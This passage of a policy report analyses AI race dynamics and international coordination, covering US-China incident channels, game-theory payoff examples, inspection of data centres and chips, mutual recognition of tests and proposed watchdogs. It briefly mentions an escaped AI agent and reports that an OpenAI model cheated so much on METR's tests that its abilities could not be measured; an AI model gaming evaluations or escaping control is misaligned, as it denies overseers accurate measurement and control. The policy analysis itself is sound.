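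But the channel means that, on paper, China is now better placed than Australia to hear from Washington about a runaway American agent. In practice, Australian officials can telephone people they know in Washington, and there is little danger that Canberra would retaliate. Allies need an early warning with enough technical detail to protect their own hospitals and databases, rather than a crisis line designed for rivals. The US-China texts would not provide that warning even if Washington copied them word for word for every ally.

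The EU may be able to obtain the audits without an invitation, because a report on a model's safety controls looks like the kind of document that the Commission can now demand under the AI Act. The companies might resist, especially over unreleased models, but they would find it hard to claim that no such report existed after promising one to the White House. Britain could try something similar if Parliament passes the inspection powers that the government proposed in October. Smaller countries would have to rely on contracts, for example by asking for a summary of the latest audit before a ministry buys a model.

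The standards due on 31 January give allies a more immediate opening. They could ask for one modest addition requiring a company whose model enters a system abroad to tell that country's government within a fixed number of hours. This would not create an international body or give foreigners control over an American model, so it should be compatible with what Kratsios told the Security Council.

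## The argument that coordination loses the race, and proposals to answer it

Opponents of coordination often answer requests like these by pointing to China. The AI Action Plan and Vance's Paris speech both contain parts of their argument, which has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military benefits.
2. Coordinating with other countries slows the leader down.
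3. Rivals, above all China, will not slow down in return.
4. Coordination therefore costs the leader more than it gains.

The conclusion follows if the other three claims are largely true. But coordination can mean anything from a list of telephone numbers to a halt lasting years, and an argument against a long halt may not apply to more modest measures.

### How much a lead is worth

A lead would matter most if AI systems did much of the work of improving AI. A country a few months ahead would then also have better automated researchers, which could widen its lead. OpenAI expects AI systems may be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

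*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of falling behind as a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and the intensity of the rivalry. Suppose the intensity is 1, American capability is 10 and Chinese capability is 8, so American security is 2. If the United States pauses while China gains 3, American security falls to −1, although American models are as good as before.

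This explains why a government might refuse to pause, but the formula has no term for an accident that hurts both countries. Any safety measure that slows a country therefore lowers its score, even if it prevents a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, assumes that losing control of a superintelligent system would harm both the developer and its rival, and that the harm could be greater than the value of winning.

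Leads also shrink because rivals learn from published research, from people who change jobs and from the leader's products. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from a measurement, but some spread of this kind would help explain why the American lead is so short.

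### How far ahead the United States is

Nobody outside the companies can measure the true gap, because developers keep their newest models private for a time. Researchers usually compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models on sale instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks. The American testing institute, CAISI (2026), made a more direct comparison by testing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models.

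| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
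| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test questions. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model was only about two months behind. A developer can publish the tests that suit it, and public questions may end up in a model's training data. CAISI works for a rival government, but its figure deserves weight because it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that were not public. Raschka's figure is much more recent and covers a newer model.

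The gap in late 2026 is therefore probably between three and nine months, and it could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

These numbers support both sides. If the lead is three months, delaying American progress by 30 days would use up a third of it, so it is reasonable to worry about small delays. But a lead of three to nine months is a poor substitute for safety agreements. A dangerous ability that appears in an American model this winter may be in a free Chinese download by the autumn, and an American government that wants to contain it will need China's help.

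### Whether coordination slows the leader

The Biden administration required developers to share some test results with the federal government. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, President Trump called this one of his predecessor's most "radical practices" and a threat to the American lead over China. Reporting takes staff time away from improving models, and a company may delay a launch while it waits for officials to respond.

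Gan's model gives the worry some support. In the model, if only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world rises. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when its AI models are powerful, which lets a less careful follower catch up at a dangerous stage.

Most of what allies have asked for is much lighter than that. Warning Canberra after an agent escapes takes no time away from research. Testers can examine a finished model while the company trains the next one, so delaying a launch by a month need not delay research by a month. In Gan's model, even a complete halt would not end the lead immediately. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it soon runs out of the leader's ideas to copy. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4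 months, so a halt would end the lead sooner if China closed the gap in chips.

A leading country that refuses to coordinate can also lose customers. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the spread of American AI matters at least as much to competitiveness as its technical lead, and that every unpredictable cut-off pushes foreign buyers towards cheaper Chinese models. He works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, so he cares who wins the race.

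### Whether rivals will reciprocate

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. A month earlier, the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the results of official talks between the two governments, which began in Geneva in May 2024, as modest.

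The best result they mention is the joint statement of November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. A much less cooperative American government agreed to the incident channel of September 2026. Both agreements are narrow and neither slows anyone's AI development, so they show that China will reciprocate when it has to give up little, but not that it would accept a halt.

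*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when rivals would hold back out of self-interest. Two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI models while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the better model gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a firm gains nothing by winning a market that is about to disappear. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

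Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its newest abilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so it is more tempted to cheat. This is a practical problem because frontier developers already use models internally before releasing them.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states. They describe four "worlds" in which two states choose whether to race or pause. In one, both pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat. In another, both race because each fears the other's advantage more than catastrophe. In a third, a world of "trust", both would rather pause together but worry about being cheated. In the last, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is the outcome American critics of coordination expect. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and two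 of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute. They still concede that the room for an agreement to pause currently seems limited.

In both papers, what governments do depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, he makes Chinese restraint less likely, since Beijing has less reason to expect the same from him. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that an agreement would also bind the rival, making it less likely to gain a decisive advantage. People who fear Chinese superiority therefore have a reason to want an agreement, if they can check that China complies.

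Much of what allies want doesn't depend on China. The United States can warn Australia about an escaped AI agent, or accept a British test, whatever China does.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between caution and speed without knowing the other's choice. If both choose caution, each gets 4. If both choose speed, each gets 2 because accidents are more likely. If only one chooses speed, it gets 5, while the other falls behind and gets 0. Each cell below lists A's result first.

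| | B is cautious | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A speeds | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by speeding up, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B speeds up. The same is true for B, so both speed up and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. The race argument has this same structure, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

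Now suppose that speeding alone pays only 3. If B is cautious, A prefers caution, because 4 is more than 3. If B speeds, A still prefers speed. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to be cautious. Call that chance *p*:

- Caution pays 4 with chance *p* and 0 otherwise, which is 4*p* on average.
- Speed pays 3 with chance *p* and 2 otherwise, which is 2 + *p* on average.

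Caution is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is more than two thirds. If A puts the chance at 60%, speed has the higher expected payoff, at 2.6 compared with 2.4 for caution. If inspectors visit B, find nothing suspicious and persuade A that the chance is 80%, caution has the higher expected payoff, at 3.2 compared with 2.8 for speed. A's better choice changes because it has learned more about B, not because either country has become kinder.

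Verification can also change the payoffs. In the harsher case, where speeding alone yields 5, suppose that inspectors catch two out of three cheats in time. When they do, the other country speeds up too, and both get 2. A cheat now gets 5 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3. The cautious country averages 1⅓ against a cheat instead of 0. With both changes, A should be cautious if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will be.

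In this example, mutual caution becomes stable once inspectors catch more than one in three cheats. Gan's model uses different payoffs and gives a similar threshold of 32%. But at that rate about 68% of cheats still succeed, and a defence ministry may not be reassured that cheating leaves the cheater worse off on average.

Customers can also lower the gain from speeding alone. Suppose foreign hospitals, banks and ministries stop buying from a country that skips agreed tests, and the lost sales cut its payoff from 5 to 3. The payoff when both sides speed need not fall, because buyers would have no cautious supplier to turn to. Allies that don't build frontier models can still reduce the gain from speeding alone by making the agreed tests a condition of purchase.

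The example is simplified. Its payoffs are invented and equal for each country, while the United States is actually ahead and has more to lose by halting development. The countries choose once, between two extremes, and no company lobbies them. Inspections cost nothing and never raise a false alarm. Portugal and Kenya get no payoff, although an accident could hurt them as much as it would hurt the countries that chose to speed.

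### What inspectors can check

| What to check | How | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines; electricity records | What the chips inside are computing |
| Chip shipments | Sales and customs records; counting chips on site | Smuggled chips, and domestic production the country doesn't declare |
| Abilities of a model | Tests by people with proper access | Models the developer doesn't hand over |

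These methods work reasonably well for the biggest projects, because a cluster that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to conceal. They work badly for things that are small or easy to copy. Stolen model weights fit on a few storage drives, and a new training method may exist only in a researcher's notes. Satellite images also can't show whether a known data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a secret model.

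Even a cooperative test can fail. The evaluator METR found in June 2026 that it could not reliably measure an OpenAI model's abilities because the model cheated so much on its tests, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. They also describe techniques for spreading one training run over data centres in several countries. These would help small countries pool their chips but also make it easier to hide a large project in several small buildings.

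Some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware, so that owners can prove how they have used their chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging any agreement by how much it improves the chances of the first country to break it. By that standard, a good inspection system has to stop a cheat from building a large lead before anyone responds, even if it doesn't prevent all cheating. But if somebody defeats the chips' safeguards, the system could falsely reassure other countries.

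A long pause also becomes more vulnerable to cheating over time. Gan examined the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. But both countries would keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a secret programme could catch up. In Gan's example, a cheating follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months after two years.

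Faster detection costs more, and beyond some point the two governments would rather race than pay for it. With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation lasts almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These durations are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real payoffs. The lesson is that a pause should come with either a schedule for tightening inspections or a planned end.

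Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but governments may care more about what inspectors see. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how to attack it or copy its methods, and both the US and Chinese governments will take that risk into account.

### Coordination that costs little time

Three proposals respond mainly to the claim that coordination slows the leader.

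#### Mutual recognition of tests

Rasser wants the United States and its allies to accept each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten members of the international testing network and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. A developer could then take one approved report to several governments.

Countries could do less testing if they accepted one another's results. Suppose five countries each require a four-week test of every new frontier model, and developers release ten such models a year. The countries would carry out 50 tests, which is 200 weeks of work for a testing team. If one country tested each model and the others accepted the result, they would need only ten tests, or 40 weeks. The other four countries might still each spend a week per model checking local languages and laws, which would add 40 weeks and bring the total to 80.

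This hardly slows growth, and it could bring launches forward. For now the benefit is mostly hypothetical, because few governments require such tests. It would become real if Britain and others passed the laws their legislators are asking for.

The main weakness of Rasser's proposal is that one bad test would mislead five governments instead of one. Rasser would start with mutual recognition and agree on common test standards afterwards. That order seems wrong, given how much the network's first scores for a single model differed. Governments should recognise each other's results only for tests whose methods they have already agreed on.

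#### Guaranteed access and notice

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* asks, but does not answer, what contracts, technology and institutions could durably guarantee middle powers' access to imported frontier AI. One reasonable answer would be an agreement in which the United States lists the grounds on which it may suspend a partner's access, gives 30 days' notice except in an emergency, and explains any emergency suspension in writing within days. The developer would promise to keep an older model running during a suspension so that, for example, a hospital in Lisbon could still book appointments.

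An agreement like this would not slow American research, and it would probably help American sales. But the government would have to give up some freedom to act and some leverage over its partners, which makes an agreement hard to get. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, considers a grand agreement on AI between the EU and the United States infeasible at present and suggests smaller steps to improve mutual understanding.

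Countries with something to offer may do better. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes the UAE's alignment with the United States as a choice made from a position of strength. Lithuania has less to bargain with and would probably need to negotiate as part of a group. Even a signed guarantee could fail when a partner most needed it, because a president who believed there was an emergency could suspend access before any dispute over the treaty was resolved. The notice period is more dependable, since a government has less reason to break a promise that delays it by only 30 days.

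#### A standing American review agency

After the June order, Rasser proposed that Congress turn CAISI into an independent agency with its own legal powers. The agency would review each frontier model for up to 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported an urgent danger, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. That order would lapse unless the agency published a full decision within 30 days.

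The agency could match the remedy to the problem. For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, it might require only a repair and some monitoring. For a more serious one, it might limit the number of users and require better records of what they do. It would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. Courts could review its decisions.

Rasser expects most of the 30 days to overlap with testing that companies already do, so most launches would be delayed by much less than a month. He also thinks approval could help companies sell abroad, much as a shared federal security standard helped American agencies buy cloud services. The sums involved are small. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

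Critics fear that the companies or the White House would capture the agency. Rasser's safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, several competing outside evaluators, and a date when the agency would close unless Congress renewed it. These would help, but the agency would also need authority over models that a company is still testing if it is to prevent accidents like the July break-ins.

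The Federation of American Scientists suggests a lighter version that would be quicker than creating an agency. The Defense Department would name existing federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. But the government would have no power designed for suspending a model, so officials might use export controls again. Allies would probably benefit more from Rasser's plan, which combines the agency with mutual recognition and would publish findings on what the Americans had decided and why.

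### Agreements that need China's consent

#### Narrow bans with verification

Some proposals try to change the rival's behaviour instead of working around it. The least demanding is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, according to Xinhua. Every state could make such use a crime, require developers to test whether their models help with it, and share the test methods.

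A ban on AI help with engineering diseases would hardly slow growth, because very few legitimate customers want that help. Some biologists would lose time when filters blocked their legitimate work by mistake. An engineered disease would spread beyond the country that made it, so China has as much reason as the United States to accept the ban.

The main difficulty with the ban is checking compliance. Testers can find out whether a company's model refuses dangerous requests, but not what a military laboratory does with an open-weight model on its own computers. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had an inspection system, and adding AI doesn't make inspection any easier. The ban would work mainly against criminals and careless companies, but it would still be worth having. The promise about AI and nuclear weapons is also hard to check, because outsiders can't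 inspect a country's launch systems.

#### An international watchdog

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted much stronger coordination. Gizmodo reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would let the world "take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global AI development would probably be good, if it were possible. Finland and Norway later asked the UN to explore an institution with some of the same functions.

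Such a body would need to know who is training what, decide when the danger justifies a slowdown, and confirm that everyone has complied. How much it slowed growth would depend on how often it acted. In a year without a slowdown, companies might only file reports, but a six-month slowdown could be very expensive for a company that had borrowed to build data centres.

Self-interest may explain part of the two companies' support for a watchdog. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a watchdog could make them look responsible to investors and burden smaller competitors. But self-interest doesn't explain all of it, because the watchdog could also slow their own products. A more serious weakness of the proposal is that it depends on China reciprocating, which is what critics doubt most. It also needs the support of the American government, which currently rejects international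 oversight even by bodies with no power to slow anyone down.

A cautious version could start with the checks that already work. Its staff could register large data centres, compare declared chips with sales records and collect incident reports, but would have no authority over the pace of research. If that went well for a few years, governments would have some evidence on whether to trust it with more. Kratsios would reasonably see this as the kind of drift he warned about, so the founding agreement could require each national parliament to approve any new power.

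### Building models together

The last proposal addresses the claim that whoever leads in AI gains decisive benefits. Middle powers would have less to fear from an American or Chinese lead if they had a good model of their own. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who work on AI governance with Uppsala University, want mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere to build one together by pooling their chips, electricity, researchers and data. A few countries would start, and others could join later. Sweden might contribute low-carbon power and research talent, while a partner with more chips provided computing. Members would be guaranteed access to the model and have a say in how developers trained and tested it.

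This would not slow the United States. It would cost the members a great deal, and they would start far behind. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and pooling chips would not give the members any more of them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques for sharing a training run at the scale of the largest models.

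The project could also make the race harder to stop, because a third frontier developer would be one more party that has to agree to any limits. Its government backers might be as reluctant to pause as Washington is. Democratic ownership may make the project more careful, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey rightly say that it doesn't guarantee this.

Other researchers would spend the money differently. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks middle powers should compete to use frontier AI well in their governments and economies, a race they could lead. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships around complementary strengths instead of unattainable independence.

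A joint model seems most useful as insurance. Even if it were a year behind the best American system, a model good enough to manage a hospital's records or scan a ministry's software for flaws would let the participating countries survive a suspension of access and negotiate from a stronger position for access to a better one. Building it would cost much less than catching up, and they could start with an existing open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.
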